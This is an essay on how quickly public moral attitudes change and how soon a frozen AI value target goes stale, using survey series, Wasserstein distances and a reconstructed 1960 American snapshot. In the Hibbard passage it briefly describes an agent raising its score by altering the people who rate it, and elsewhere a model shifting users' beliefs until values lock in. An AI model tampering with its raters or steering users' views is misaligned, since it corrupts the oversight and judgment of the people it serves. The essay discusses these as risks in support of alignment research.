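# How fast moral attitudes change, and how soon a frozen value target for AI goes out of date

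## Frozen value targets and the surveys that can date them

A value snapshot, or frozen target, is a record of a population's moral values on one date that an artificial intelligence (AI) system keeps using without revision. As people's moral views change, the snapshot gradually becomes a less accurate record of what they value. Pollsters have asked the public some of the same moral questions for decades, and their results allow a rough estimate of how quickly this happens and how soon the target would need revising.

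The idea of a frozen value target comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. The alignment target is whatever the builders try to make the system act on, such as its user's wishes, a written code, or the public's moral judgment. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers and found that definitions of value alignment varied and were often shallow, and that some papers gave none. It proposed defining value alignment as an ongoing process between people and autonomous agents. A target that builders set once and never revisit would not meet that definition, but the usual technical methods do not prevent it.

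### How a target freezes

A language model learns grammar from its training text, along with the moral assumptions of the people who wrote it. Developers stop collecting this text at a cutoff date, which is the latest possible date for the resulting snapshot of values. Much of the text is older, so the snapshot blends the values of several periods.

Developers then usually collect preference ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. The developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The raters may work for a few months, but their judgments stay in the reward model for as long as anyone uses it. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that these ratings carry the moral blind spots of their period,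 and that existing alignment algorithms do not account for changes in the raters' values over time.

A developer can also write out principles and train the system to follow them. A phrase like "equal treatment" covers what its writers took it to cover at the time, even though written principles look more durable than a set of ratings.

None of this makes freezing inevitable. A company that replaces its model every year can gather new ratings and reword its principles each time. The target freezes if nobody bothers to update it, if other systems depend on the model so heavily that nobody dares to change it, or if the builders block changes on purpose. There is a respectable reason to block changes, which is discussed below.

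### Verdicts, principles and procedures

What the builders have frozen matters a good deal. They may have frozen verdicts on particular acts, such as a bank demanding a husband's signature before it lends to a married woman; general principles, such as that people deserve equal treatment; or a procedure for revising both.

Principles tend to last longer than the moral judgments people base on them. In 1776, slaveholders signed a declaration stating that all men are created equal. Americans still endorse that sentence but reject much of what the signers thought it allowed. So a list of principles can look up to date long after most people have stopped accepting its original interpretation.

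The best-known attack on fixed lists is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Yudkowsky complained that people who proposed a few great moral principles for AI never allowed for having chosen the wrong ones. He also thought that any such list would leave too much out. He imagined human motivation as a sum of 245 components, of which ten commandments somehow carried the first ten into a machine. The machine would ignore the other 235, and might, for example, keep people from harm at the cost of their liberty.

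Yudkowsky's omissions are things people already care about that the programmers fail to write down. A snapshot also has a worse kind of gap, the missing question, which is a moral issue the snapshot does not cover because nobody was asking about it at the time. Even the most careful programmers would have left it off the list.

His alternative was to build in a procedure for working out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up farther together and were more the people they wished to be. The system would act where these extrapolated wishes agree and hold back where they diverge, and it could replace its own starting rules if the wishes favoured that. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an undated page on a website that explains mathematics and alignment, illustrates the appeal with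 two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Each would object if the other programmed his own figure into an AI, but both might accept an AI that held only the rules for weighing evidence.

A procedure for choosing values can also be frozen with a mistake in it. When one objector wanted the system to grant each individual their own wish, Yudkowsky refused to start there, because the programmers would have to decide how one person's wishes limit another's, and any mistake in that decision would be permanent. A procedure may also simply defend a conclusion its user already holds. In Yudkowsky's later thought experiment, *Archimedes's Chronophone*, a device sends Archimedes a speaker's way of thinking rather than the speaker's words. If a modern speaker looks for arguments to support the present era's view of political privilege, Archimedes receives a careful case for the privileges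 of wealthy male landowners.

Pollsters mostly ask for verdicts, so the rates of change in their figures apply most directly to frozen verdicts, less directly to frozen principles, and hardly at all to a procedure that does its own revising.

### The argument from past centuries

The case against freezing an AI's values usually starts from history. Hardly anyone today would want to live under the moral views of 1800, let alone 1500, though people then were about as confident in their views as people are now. Unless the present is different, later generations will probably feel the same about our views, and a powerful system that enforced today's views would make them live under old moral views, which nobody today would accept. The weak point is the assumption that the present is not special, because someone who thinks the large moral questions are now mostly settled can accept all the history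 and still reject the conclusion.

Yudkowsky made an early version of this argument about AI. He noted that people who were not yet old could remember when Black Americans had to ride at the back of the bus, and wondered whether his own time would look barbarous in a few years. He wanted the system to extrapolate far enough to reach the point where people recognise some normal practice as a crime, as happened with slavery. He suggested that keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school, among other practices, might come to be seen this way.

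Later in the essay, Yudkowsky imagines people in the America of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Defenders of slavery would be appalled, but so would most abolitionists. They would recoil from interracial marriage and might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led there. He uses the example to consider whether programmers should look at the future their system would bring about and stop it if they dislike what they see. The people of 1800 might well have used such a veto. Yudkowsky does not reject the check outright. He considers a single "Last Judge" who could answer only yes or no, and leaves the matter open. But the example suggests that horror at a future society is poor evidence against it.

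Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, reached the same worry from the mathematics of agents. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, describes an agent that chooses actions by predicting how people would rate the futures that follow. He had to decide which people. If the raters are the people living in the future in question, the agent can raise its score by altering them until they are easy to please. So his utility function has three slots: the history from which the agent learned its model of the world, the moment at which people do the judging, and the future that they judge. He fills the first two with the present, $h_m$, and leaves only the future, $h'$, to vary:

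$$u(h_m, h') = u(h_m, h_m, h')$$

This freezes the target for a good reason, which is to remove the incentive to tamper with the raters. But Hibbard asked, "Would we want our current world run according to human prejudices of past centuries?" He concluded that the agent must periodically redefine its utility function, perhaps at every time step. He could not leave this to the agent's choice, because under certain conditions an agent that maximises a utility function will not choose to change it. He therefore built the redefinition into the agent, so that it happens whether or not the current function favours it. Hibbard granted that an evolving utility function has risks but judged that one badly out of step with humanity was a bigger risk, though he did not quantify either.

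In the most extreme version, on the Arbital page, the ancient Greeks instruct a superintelligence to bring about glorious deaths in battle, and the reader has to work out what they could have done instead without dooming everyone after them. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, consider the objection that if the Greeks would have built their moral failures into a machine, perhaps nobody should try to align one to current values. They accept the premise but reject the conclusion. They argue that nothing of value can exist in a future without life, so doubts about ethics are no reason to leave powerful systems uncontrolled. They recommend building systems whose goals people deliberately change as they identify moral mistakes, while guarding against unintentional goal drift, which they consider a serious mistake.

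They also mention an AI trained in the 1960s, with moral defects that many people at the time would not have recognized as defects. This example is less dramatic than the Greeks but much more useful, because pollsters were already at work in the 1960s.

The extreme outcome these writers fear is value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes so firmly established that later change is very hard or impossible. A frozen target need not lead to lock-in, because people can ignore an outdated system or switch it off. Lock-in requires the system to have enough influence to stop people's own views from changing, and Qiu and colleagues describe how it could gain that influence without coercion. Language models already work as tutors, assistants and companions, and conversations with an opinionated model shift what its users believe. If developers then train the next model on those users' judgments,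 the old values carry over to the new model.

This loop makes it harder to measure how outdated a target has become. If a system kept public opinion from changing, its target would still match public opinion closely, but the match would be a symptom of the problem. Past rates of change may also be a poor guide to a society with such a system, because they come from societies without one.

### Putting dates to the argument

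Even a developer who fully accepts the argument from past centuries cannot tell whether a target set in 2026 will last until 2030 or 2090. The usual comparisons span two hundred years or more than two thousand, and change over a gap that long fits slow, steady movement and a few sudden reversals equally well. *ProgressGym* models change over time, but in steps of a century, which is too coarse to distinguish 2030 from 2090.

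Writers also choose examples such as slavery and glorious death because opinion on them has changed, and they pass over the many acts, such as killing a neighbour for his goods, that people condemned then and still condemn. A fair estimate needs to average over a basket of moral questions chosen without first checking which answers changed. It also needs a stated population. "The values of ancient Greece" are largely those of the free men who left writings, and a snapshot of slaveholders' values in 1800 would have differed from one of abolitionists' values. Ratings gathered in one country may go out of date there and may never have fitted the country next door.

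Repeated surveys can supply the missing rates of change. Every few years, interviewers ask a new sample of the same population the same question in the same words. Most of the data come from three programmes.

George Gallup founded his polling organisation in the United States in 1935. Its record is the longest of the three but the least regular, because its staff asked about what was in the news and often went years without repeating a question. The wording changed as well. In 1937 Gallup asked Americans whether they would vote for a woman for president if she were qualified "in every other respect", and later versions dropped that phrase. In the early years Gallup also tried to make its samples represent voters rather than all adults, so Black Southerners, whom their states kept from voting, barely appear. Since 2001 it has run a more systematic series. Each May its interviewers read a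 list of practices to about a thousand American adults and ask whether each is "morally acceptable or morally wrong".

The General Social Survey covers a shorter period and is much more carefully run. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, has run it since 1972, in most years up to 1994 and every second year after that, though the pandemic delayed the 2020 round to 2021. Each round surveys a national sample of about 1,400 to 4,500 adults living in households in the United States. Its designers meant it to measure change, so they keep the wording of a core set of questions fixed. One of these asks about sexual relations between two adults of the same sex and offers the answers "always wrong", "almost always wrong", "wrong only sometimes" and "not wrong at all".

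Only the World Values Survey allows comparisons across much of the world. It grew out of a European study in 1981, and the political scientist Ronald Inglehart led it for decades. National teams interview adults, usually a thousand or more in each country, in waves roughly five years apart. They ask people to rate acts such as divorce, abortion and suicide on a scale from 1, never justifiable, to 10, always justifiable. The first wave covered about two dozen countries, counting those in the European study, and most of them were rich. The seventh, from 2017 to 2022, covered more than sixty. Many countries have taken part only once or twice, which is too few times to establish a trend.

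Figures like these can be used to measure staleness, the distance between the attitudes a snapshot records and those the same population holds later. The next section expresses that distance as a number. Staleness doesn't depend on how faithfully an AI follows its target, since a system can misread a current target or follow a stale one exactly. It also doesn't depend on whether attitudes improved. A thirty-year-old snapshot would be equally stale whether the population had since become kinder to strangers or crueller by the same amount.

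## Measuring the distance between a snapshot and later attitudes

To measure how out of date a snapshot is, someone has to decide what it stores about each question, which questions to include, how much weight to give each one, and how to measure the distance between old and new answers. Any of these choices can change the result, sometimes by a lot.

Researchers who test language models against opinion surveys have already worked through most of this, because they also need to measure how far apart two sets of answers are. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring staleness. It tests whether language models can follow changes in public attitudes, which required first measuring how far the public itself had moved. The models mostly underestimated large changes. The paper uses the World Values Survey from 1995 to 2022 and the International Social Survey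 Programme (ISSP) from 1985 to 2022. Each year, the ISSP's national teams ask their own populations a common set of questions on one topic, and they return to each topic about once a decade.

### Storing one answer or all of them

The simplest snapshot stores the most common answer to each question. Two of Saha and colleagues' examples show how badly this can go.

In 1996 and 2018, interviewers for the World Values Survey asked adults in Bangladesh what they thought of "having the army rule" as a way of governing the country. Among those who gave an opinion, the share calling it very bad fell from 70.1% to 38.9%, but "very bad" was still the most common of the four answers. A snapshot that recorded only the most common answer in 1996 would therefore still have looked up to date in 2018, although the share calling army rule very good or fairly good had risen from 6.8% to 39.0%.

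In 1987 and 1992, ISSP interviewers asked people in the United States how much conflict there was between the unemployed and people with jobs. The most common answer was "not very strong" in 1987, with 43.3%, and "strong" in 1992, with 40.4%. A snapshot that recorded only the most common answer would have been wrong after five years, although no answer's share had changed by more than 4.5 percentage points.

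The American case is also a majority flip, meaning that the majority moved from one side of the question to the other. The share who saw strong or very strong conflict rose from 49.0% to 53.0%. On a question with four answers, a majority flip and a change in the top answer need not happen together, because well under half the population may give the top answer. Neither happened in Bangladesh, where 61% still called army rule bad in 2018.

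Whether a snapshot needs to record more than the majority's view depends on what the AI does with it. A system that acted only on the majority's view would have behaved the same way in Bangladesh for 22 years, and its builders could fairly say that nothing had gone wrong. But a system that told a user in 2018 that hardly anyone in the country favoured army rule would have been badly mistaken. Storing the full distribution of answers seems clearly better, because developers can work out the majority from the distribution but not the reverse. This adds three or four numbers per question.

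Even a full distribution of answers to every question doesn't show how people's answers to different questions are related. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, gives the example that people who want religion to play a stronger role in society may be more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. He measured how strongly the answers to each pair of questions were related, and compared those patterns across countries and language models. The model setup whose average answers were closest to Americans' had a pattern further from the American one than any two human populations in his sample were from each other. Relationships like these could also change over time without changing the national distribution. If support for army rule rose among city dwellers and fell by the same amount among villagers, the national distribution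 could stay the same, and comparing it with an older national snapshot would not reveal the change.

### Choosing and weighting the questions

The word "basket" comes from price statistics. Statisticians measure inflation by tracking what a fixed list of goods costs each year, and the result depends on which goods they include. Likewise, how much moral attitudes appear to change depends on which questions researchers track.

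Saha and colleagues set their rules for choosing questions in advance, which guards against picking questions because the answers changed. They kept a question if at least two survey waves had used it with the same ordered set of answers and at least 500 people had answered it in the given country and wave. They dropped questions about personal details, questions about how often people do something, and questions that made sense in only one country. That left 408 questions: 106 on government, democracy and institutions, 99 on religion and national identity, 83 on inequality, work and economic values, 74 on family, health and social attitudes, and 46 on the environment, science and technology.

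Many of the questions behind the *ChronoCulture* figures are not strictly moral. For example, whether there is much conflict between workers and the unemployed is a matter of perception. The figures therefore describe how fast public attitudes in general go out of date, and answers to purely moral questions might change faster or slower. Someone choosing moral questions from the World Values Survey would probably start with those on whether acts such as divorce and suicide are justifiable.

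The measured distance also depends on how the questions are weighted. If every question counts equally, a topic's weight depends on how many questions the questionnaire's writers included on it. In the *ChronoCulture* basket, government and democracy then make up 26% of the total (106 of 408 questions), and the environment, science and technology 11% (46 of 408). If each of the five topics counted equally, each would make up 20%. Libovický's point about linked answers also applies here, because if ten questions all measure one underlying attitude to religion, a change in that attitude counts ten times.

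Weights based on importance to the public would be unstable because stated importance changes quickly, although they seem more principled. Gallup (2026) asks Americans in an open question to name the country's most important problem. The share naming immigration was 19% in December 2025, 10% in January 2026, 20% in February and 8% by May. A basket that used those weights would have roughly halved the weight on immigration in January and doubled it in February, so staleness would have fluctuated even if nobody had changed their mind about immigration itself.

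A developer could instead weight each question by how often the AI has to act on it, which would suit an assistant that gets a thousand questions about family life for every one about army rule. This seems the best choice for a particular product, but it doesn't help in comparing one snapshot with another, because each product would weight the questions differently. For a general estimate, it makes sense to compute the figure under more than one weighting and check whether the result holds. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026), which tests predictions of how different groups answer surveys, does this by reporting both weighted and equal-weighted averages.

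### Percentage points and Wasserstein distance

Pollsters usually describe change in percentage points. If 40% of people accept a practice one year and 55% accept it later, acceptance has risen by 15 points. For a question with two answers, this number is enough to describe the change.

When a question has more than two possible answers, the measured change can depend on where the analyst divides the scale. The Bangladesh question can be divided in three places. The share answering "very good" rose by 12.1 points, the share answering "very good" or "fairly good" rose by 32.2 points, and the share giving any answer except "very bad" rose by 31.3 points. An author who wanted to play down the change could accurately report only the 12.1-point rise.

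The normalised Wasserstein distance uses all the cuts, so there is no need to choose one. It measures how far answers must move, on average, along an ordered scale to turn one distribution into another. It ranges from 0, if the distribution hasn't changed, to 1, if everyone has moved from one end of the scale to the other.

To calculate it, take the running total of the shares up to each answer in both years, find the gap between the two totals at each step, add up the gaps, and divide by the number of steps. In symbols, where a question has $K$ evenly spaced answers and $F(k)$ is the share of people giving answer $k$ or an earlier one on the list,

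$$W = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\left|F_{\text{new}}(k)-F_{\text{old}}(k)\right|$$

For army rule in Bangladesh, the working looks like this, in percentages of those who gave an opinion:

| Answer | 1996 | 2018 | Running total, 1996 | Running total, 2018 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 1.0 | 13.1 | 1.0 | 13.1 | 12.1 |
| Fairly good | 5.8 | 25.9 | 6.8 | 39.0 | 32.2 |
| Fairly bad | 23.1 | 22.2 | 29.9 | 61.2 | 31.3 |
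| Very bad | 70.1 | 38.9 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The gaps sum to 75.6 points. Dividing by three gives 25.2 points, or a distance of about 0.25. The distance would be the same if every Bangladeshi had shifted about three-quarters of a step along the four-point scale.

The gaps in the last column are the same three percentage-point changes listed above. With evenly spaced answers, the normalised Wasserstein distance is the average percentage-point change over every point where the scale can be cut in two. A yes-or-no question has only one such cut, so the distance is the percentage-point change divided by 100.

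For the American question on conflict, the running totals were 9.8, 49.0 and 92.3 percent in 1987 and 12.6, 53.0 and 91.8 percent in 1992. The gaps of 2.8, 4.0 and 0.5 points average 2.4 points, a distance of 0.024. The most common answer to this question changed, but the responses moved about a tenth as far as they did on the question whose most common answer stayed the same.

The main alternative to the Wasserstein distance is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in each answer's share. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), a comparison of language models with survey respondents, uses both and points out that total variation ignores how far apart the answers are. If a tenth of the population moves from "very bad" to "fairly bad", total variation is 0.10 and the Wasserstein distance is 0.03. If they move to "very good" instead, both are 0.10. *Cultural Misalignment in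 Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same argument against the Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon divergences, two measures from information theory that also ignore the order of the answers.

This seems right for moral attitudes, where softening a condemnation is a smaller change than reversing it. But the measure treats all steps as equal, so going from "very bad" to "fairly bad" counts as much as going from "fairly bad" to "fairly good", although only the second moves from disapproval to approval. A developer who cares about that difference should report majority flips alongside the distance.

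The Wasserstein distance also needs answers that have an order. Some questions have no such order, such as one that asks people to pick the most important quality for a child to learn. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) uses the normalised Wasserstein distance for ordered questions and total variation for the rest. Both run from 0 to 1, so they can be averaged, but total variation is never smaller than the normalised Wasserstein distance for the same data, since nobody can move further than the whole scale. For army rule, total variation is about 0.32 and the normalised Wasserstein distance is about 0.25. A basket with many unordered questions will therefore look somewhat staler than one without them. Saha and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving unordered questions out.

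Different distance measures can give different results on the same data. Libovický compared four language models with the populations of six countries, scoring each comparison by both the mean squared difference between average answers and the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The two scores had a correlation of 0.47 across all comparisons and only 0.28 for one of the models. The measures might agree more closely when comparing two surveys of the same population than when comparing models with people, but it would still be unwise to compare staleness figures from studies that used different distances.

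### The staleness of a whole basket

Staleness is the weighted mean of the distances for all the questions in the basket. If $W_q$ is the distance for question $q$ between the snapshot's date $t_0$ and a later date $t_1$, and $w_q$ is the weight on that question, then

$$S = \frac{\sum_q w_q W_q}{\sum_q w_q}$$

and the average annual rate is $S/(t_1 - t_0)$.

An invented basket of three equally weighted questions with distances of 0.25, 0.05 and 0 has a staleness of 0.30 divided by 3, or 0.10. If the first question counted double, the figure would be 0.55 divided by 4, or about 0.14. If the original basket instead gained seven equally weighted questions on which nobody's attitude had changed, its staleness would drop to 0.03.

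Distances have no sign, so changes in opposite directions do not cancel. If a population becomes more tolerant of divorce and less tolerant of gambling, the formula counts both changes. This suits a definition of staleness that does not depend on whether a change was an improvement.

The annual rate needs more caution, because dividing by the years assumes that opinion moved steadily. For Bangladesh, the rate from 1996 to 2018 is 0.252 ÷ 22, or about 0.011 a year. *World Values Survey 2002, Wave 4* (2021), from the survey catalogue of the International Household Survey Network, lists the answers for 2002: 4.2% very good, 14.8% fairly good, 32.6% bad and 48.3% very bad. The distance from 1996 to 2002 is (3.2 + 12.2 + 21.7) ÷ 3 = 12.4 points, or 0.124, and the distance from 2002 to 2018 is (8.9 + 20.0 + 9.6) ÷ 3 = 12.8 points, or 0.128. About half of the change therefore happened in the first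 six years, at about 0.021 a year, and the rest took sixteen years, at 0.008 a year. Extrapolating the earlier rate to 2018 would give a distance of about 0.45, nearly twice the measured 0.252.

The starting date may explain some of this. According to BTI (2018), a country report from the Bertelsmann Transformation Index, a popular uprising in December 1990 ended the period of military rule in Bangladesh. People in 1996 had recently lived under army government and got rid of it, so their hostility to it may have been unusually high. The surveys also don't show how opinion changed between 2002 and 2018. A military-backed interim government took power in 2007, and Lyons's *Bangladeshis Positive Despite Political Uncertainty* reports that in Gallup interviews that May, 93% of Bangladeshis called a democratically elected government very important or essential. Support for army rule could have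 risen and fallen several times before 2018. Surveys at two dates measure only the net change, so if an attitude shifts and then returns to where it started, the measured distance is zero.

### How far attitudes moved in 72 countries

Saha and colleagues calculated the Wasserstein distance for 10,360 pairs. Each pair is one question in one country, with the answers from the oldest available survey set against those from the newest. There are 72 countries in all. The authors sorted the pairs into four groups:

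| Group | Distance | Pairs | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.03 or less | 2,607 | 25% |
| Moderate | between 0.03 and 0.10 | 5,535 | 53% |
| Strong | from 0.10 to just under 0.20 | 1,828 | 18% |
| Very strong | 0.20 or more | 390 | 4% |

The typical pair falls in the moderate group. Army rule in Bangladesh is among the most extreme 4%, so it is not representative.

The counts also limit what the average distance can be. If every pair were at the bottom of its group, the mean would be (5,535 × 0.03 + 1,828 × 0.10 + 390 × 0.20) ÷ 10,360, or about 0.04. If every pair were at the top, with the very strong ones at an impossible 1, it would be about 0.13. The equally weighted staleness of this basket is therefore between those figures, and probably nearer the lower one, since few questions can have moved close to the full length of the scale.

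Libovický's comparisons between countries help put these distances in context. He put average answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and found a mean squared difference of 0.009 between the United States and Britain and 0.069 between Germany and Iran. The square roots, about 0.09 and 0.26, roughly show the typical gaps, though squaring gives extra weight to the largest ones. Between 1996 and 2018, Bangladeshi answers on army rule changed by about as much as German and Iranian answers differ on a typical question. Most of the *ChronoCulture* pairs changed by less than the gap between the United States and Britain.

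A snapshot of only the most common answers would have missed most of the shifts in opinion, because 68.2% of the pairs whose distribution had shifted kept the same most common answer. Of the stable pairs, 8.5% changed theirs. Saha and colleagues use these figures to argue for recording full distributions, and the argument holds for measurement. The 68.2% is mildly reassuring, though, for a developer whose system acts only on the most common answer.

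The count of 10,360 gives every pair equal weight, so countries and surveys with more repeated questions count for more. The ISSP supplied 7,132 of the pairs, few of them from the Middle East, North Africa or Sub-Saharan Africa, and the World Values Survey supplied 3,228. The pairs also span different lengths of time. An ISSP question on health runs from 2011 to 2021 and one on the role of government from 1985 to 2016, so the table shows amounts of change, not rates.

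### Sampling error, wording and mode

Two survey samples from the same population will differ by chance. Saha and colleagues estimated this effect by simulating two samples of 500 people from an unchanged population, 200 times for each pair they compared. The median distance between the samples was 0.016, and it typically exceeded 0.034 in 5% of simulations, so they set the upper limit of their stable group at 0.03. All the strong and very strong shifts, and 90.1% of the moderate ones, were larger than chance would easily produce.

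IHSN's *World Values Survey 1996, Wave 3* (2021) lists 1,257 people who gave an opinion on army rule, and the World Database of Happiness lists a 2018 sample of 1,200. With samples of this size, a distance of 0.25 is far too large to be due to sampling error.

Sampling error seriously distorts small changes, because a distance can never be negative. In an average of many percentage-point changes, chance errors upward and downward tend to cancel, but distances can't cancel each other. A basket of questions on which nobody had moved would still show a staleness of around 0.016 with samples of 500. Divided by the years between surveys, that noise would look like a rate of 0.003 a year over five years but 0.0007 over 22, so rates from short intervals will tend to be too high. Sampling error also makes small changes in individual polls hard to interpret. The share of Americans who told Gallup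 (2026) that gay or lesbian relations were morally acceptable went from 64% in 2025 to 62% in 2026, but with about 750 people answering, each item has a margin of error of five points.

A change in wording can distort the measured distance far more than sampling error does, and the standard example is the question about army rule. At the start of this century, 99% of respondents in Vietnam appeared to favour military rule. A few years later the figure was about a third. Over a similar period, support fell from five-sixths to a third in Iran and from five-sixths to one-eighth in Albania. The sociologist Charles Kurzman, writing for the political science site Good Authority, traced the falls in Iran and Albania to the translations. Iranian interviewers asked about "strong government" in 2000 and "military government" in 2007. The Albanian question changed from having military rules to having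 a military regime. In Vietnam the earlier question had asked about the role of the military, and Kurzman thought the most reasonable explanation for the fall was a better translation in the next round. If the answers are treated as yes or no, the distance for Vietnam is about 0.66 in five years, even though opinion there may not have changed.

Bangladesh might have the same problem. IHSN's catalogue shows identical English wording for 1996 and 2002, but the Bengali wording interviewers used may still have differed. A new translation is somewhat less likely to explain the change, because a single one would produce one jump, but opinion in Bangladesh moved by nearly equal amounts in two separate intervals.

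Researchers usually drop people who answer "don't know" before working out percentages, which can distort the measured change in attitudes. In the Bangladeshi samples, 268 of 1,525 people said "don't know" in 1996, and 145 of 1,500 did in 2002. The share answering "very bad" fell by 21.8 points among those with an opinion, but by 14.1 points, from 57.8% to 43.7%, among everyone in the sample. Some of the apparent change came from people who started to have an opinion, or at least to voice one.

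A change in how a survey is conducted can also look like a change in attitudes. The General Social Survey relied mainly on face-to-face interviews from 1972 until the pandemic, when it moved most of them online. *The General Social Survey announces* (2021) warned users that any change in the 2021 data could reflect a change in opinion, a change in method, or both. NORC recommends that anyone reporting the 2021 and 2022 figures include a similar warning. People may admit things online that they would not tell an interviewer in person, so a jump in tolerance or intolerance in 2021 could mean only that they answered more candidly. Interviewers also used to accept some answers only if respondents volunteered them, which is hard to reproduce on a web page, and NORC advises caution about merging the old and new versions of those questions.

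The preprint *Mode Effects and Temporal Continuity in the General Social Survey* describes one partial remedy, which is to weight the people who spoke to an interviewer in 2022 and 2024 separately from those who answered online, so that each group matches the same population totals. A researcher can then compare the interviewed group with the older interviews.

A harder problem is that people may start using the answer scale differently. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), people rated research ideas in two waves, and one human-written idea that appeared unchanged in both was rated 0.44 points higher in the second. The researchers had tuned an AI evaluator to the first wave's ratings, and the AI ideas in the second wave scored 0.29 points higher than those in the first. This apparent improvement disappeared when they subtracted each person's drift on the unchanged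 idea. Pollsters could make the same correction if they had a moral question on which opinion had certainly not changed, but it is hard to see how anyone could identify one in advance.

### Questions nobody asked and questions everybody argues about

All the measurements so far require someone to have asked the same question twice. If nobody was asking a question at the time of the snapshot, there is no earlier answer to compare with later ones, and the staleness formula doesn't account for such questions.

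Gallup's yearly list of 20 moral issues, which The Washington Times (2026) describes, includes the cloning of animals, which a pollster in 1960 had no reason to ask about. Price statisticians have the same difficulty with new products, since a mobile phone has no price in 1960. A gap in one survey is a different problem. The ISSP questions on the environment in *ChronoCulture* start in 1993, but many people had views on pollution before then, and other pollsters had asked about it.

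The usual treatment is to leave out questions missing from the snapshot, which amounts to assuming that the snapshot is as stale on them as on the rest. Suppose a later basket has 100 equally weighted questions, the snapshot covers 90 of them, and its staleness on those 90 is 0.08. The other ten could each have any distance from 0 to 1. The true figure for the whole basket therefore lies between 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.072 and 0.072 + 0.1 = 0.172, so it could be more than double the reported 0.08. In practice the AI would extend its old judgments to the ten missing questions somehow, and no survey from the time of the snapshot could show how well. A report should give the number of missing questions next to the staleness figure.

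Missing questions may hide change, but the choice of issues in surveys probably exaggerates it. Pollsters have little reason to ask whether murder or theft is wrong. Gallup's list leans towards sex, marriage, medicine and the end of life, where Americans disagree. News organisations are more likely to pay for polls on questions that divide people, and opinion has more room to move on a question that splits people 50–50 than on one where 99% agree. An encyclopedia article on the *European Values Study* reports that analysis after each wave of the related World Values Survey showed some questions to be of little value. This is weak evidence of how the designers chose, but a question that everyone answers the same way would be an obvious one to drop.

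If Gallup's 20 issues had an average distance of 0.10 over some period, adding 20 acts that everyone condemned throughout would cut the average to 0.05. Both figures are correct, but the lower one no longer measures staleness on disputed issues alone, and it depends on how many undisputed acts someone chose to add. It may still be closer to what users would notice in a system that mostly handles everyday requests, where nobody disputes that it should not help with a theft.

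## A 1960 snapshot compared with American polls since

By 1960, American pollsters had asked enough moral questions to allow a rough score for the AI that Hendrycks and colleagues imagined, one trained on the attitudes of the 1960s. The basket here covers nine topics: marriage between Black and white people, school integration, a woman as president, paid work for married women, sex before marriage, same-sex relations, the death penalty, abortion and extramarital affairs. Anyone choosing topics today already knows which attitudes collapsed, so this basket probably shows more staleness than one chosen in 1960 would.

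### What the snapshot would have recorded

The death penalty has the best polling record. In 1953, Gallup settled on the wording "Are you in favor of the death penalty for a person convicted of murder?" In 1960, 53% of Americans said yes, 36% said no and 11% had no opinion, according to the Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics' *Attitudes toward the death penalty for persons convicted of murder* (1996).

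The closest poll to 1960 on marriage between Black and white people is from 1958, when Gallup first asked and 4% approved (*U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%*, Gallup, 2021). The 1958 question used the phrase "white and colored people", which Gallup later replaced. It is unclear whether the 4% covers all Americans, because HumanProgress' *Declining racist attitudes* gives it as a figure for white Americans only. In 1968, 17% of white adults, 56% of non-white adults and 20% of all adults approved, which implies that about 8% of the sample was non-white. If the 4% covered only white people, and non-white opinion was the same in 1958 as in 1968, the national figure in 1958 would have been about 0.92 × 4 + 0.08 × 56, or 8%. Either figure is far below the 94% who approved in 2021.

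Opinion was much closer to evenly split on some other questions. NORC asked white adults whether white and Black pupils should go to the same schools or to separate ones. About a third chose the same schools in 1942, and about half did in 1956. In Gallup's polls between 1958 and 1963, about 55% of Americans said they would vote for a qualified woman for president if their party nominated one, up from about a third in 1937.

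The third is whether a married woman should do paid work if her husband can support her. YouGov's *Tracking Americans' opinion on women from the 1930s to today* reports 18% approval in a 1936 Gallup poll and nearly 80% in a NORC poll fifty years later. A straight line between them gives about 48% in 1960, but opinion may not have changed steadily, and the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower.

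Pollsters had no usable national question on the other four matters in 1960, so the snapshot uses figures from later years. In 1969, 21% of Americans told Gallup that sex before marriage was not wrong. In 1973, when the General Social Survey first included a question about same-sex relations, 11% answered "not wrong at all". If attitudes to sex had already softened during the 1960s, these figures are too high for 1960 and make the snapshot look less out of date than it was.

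Gallup first asked about extramarital affairs in its current wording in 2001, when 7% of Americans called them morally acceptable. That figure is probably a reasonable estimate for 1960 too, because Gallup reported in 2003 that views on the subject had not changed since the late 1960s and early 1970s.

Abortion is the hardest of the nine to reconstruct. In 1962 Gallup asked about Sherri Finkbine, an Arizona television presenter who had taken thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, and had gone to Sweden for an abortion. A little over half of Americans thought she had done the right thing. Her case was so unusual that the answers are weak evidence of attitudes to abortion in general.

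### The law in 1960

A developer in 1960 who distrusted polls might have used statutes as a record of public values, and would have gotten a different snapshot.

Twenty-two states banned marriage between Black and white people, and the other 28 allowed it, although 96% of the country, or of its white population, did not approve. Gallup's *Americans Slow to Back Interracial Marriage* explains that people may disapprove of a marriage without wanting to make it a crime. HumanProgress reports that 38% of white Americans opposed laws against intermarriage in 1963, about twice the share who approved of such marriages five years later. A system that recorded only approval would have missed the people who disapproved of these marriages but opposed banning them.

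The Supreme Court had ruled against compulsory school segregation in 1954, but in 1960 fewer than one in a hundred Black children in the former Confederate states went to school with white children. Women could legally become president, but no federal law required equal pay for them or stopped private employers from turning away married women. Congress passed those laws in 1963 and 1964.

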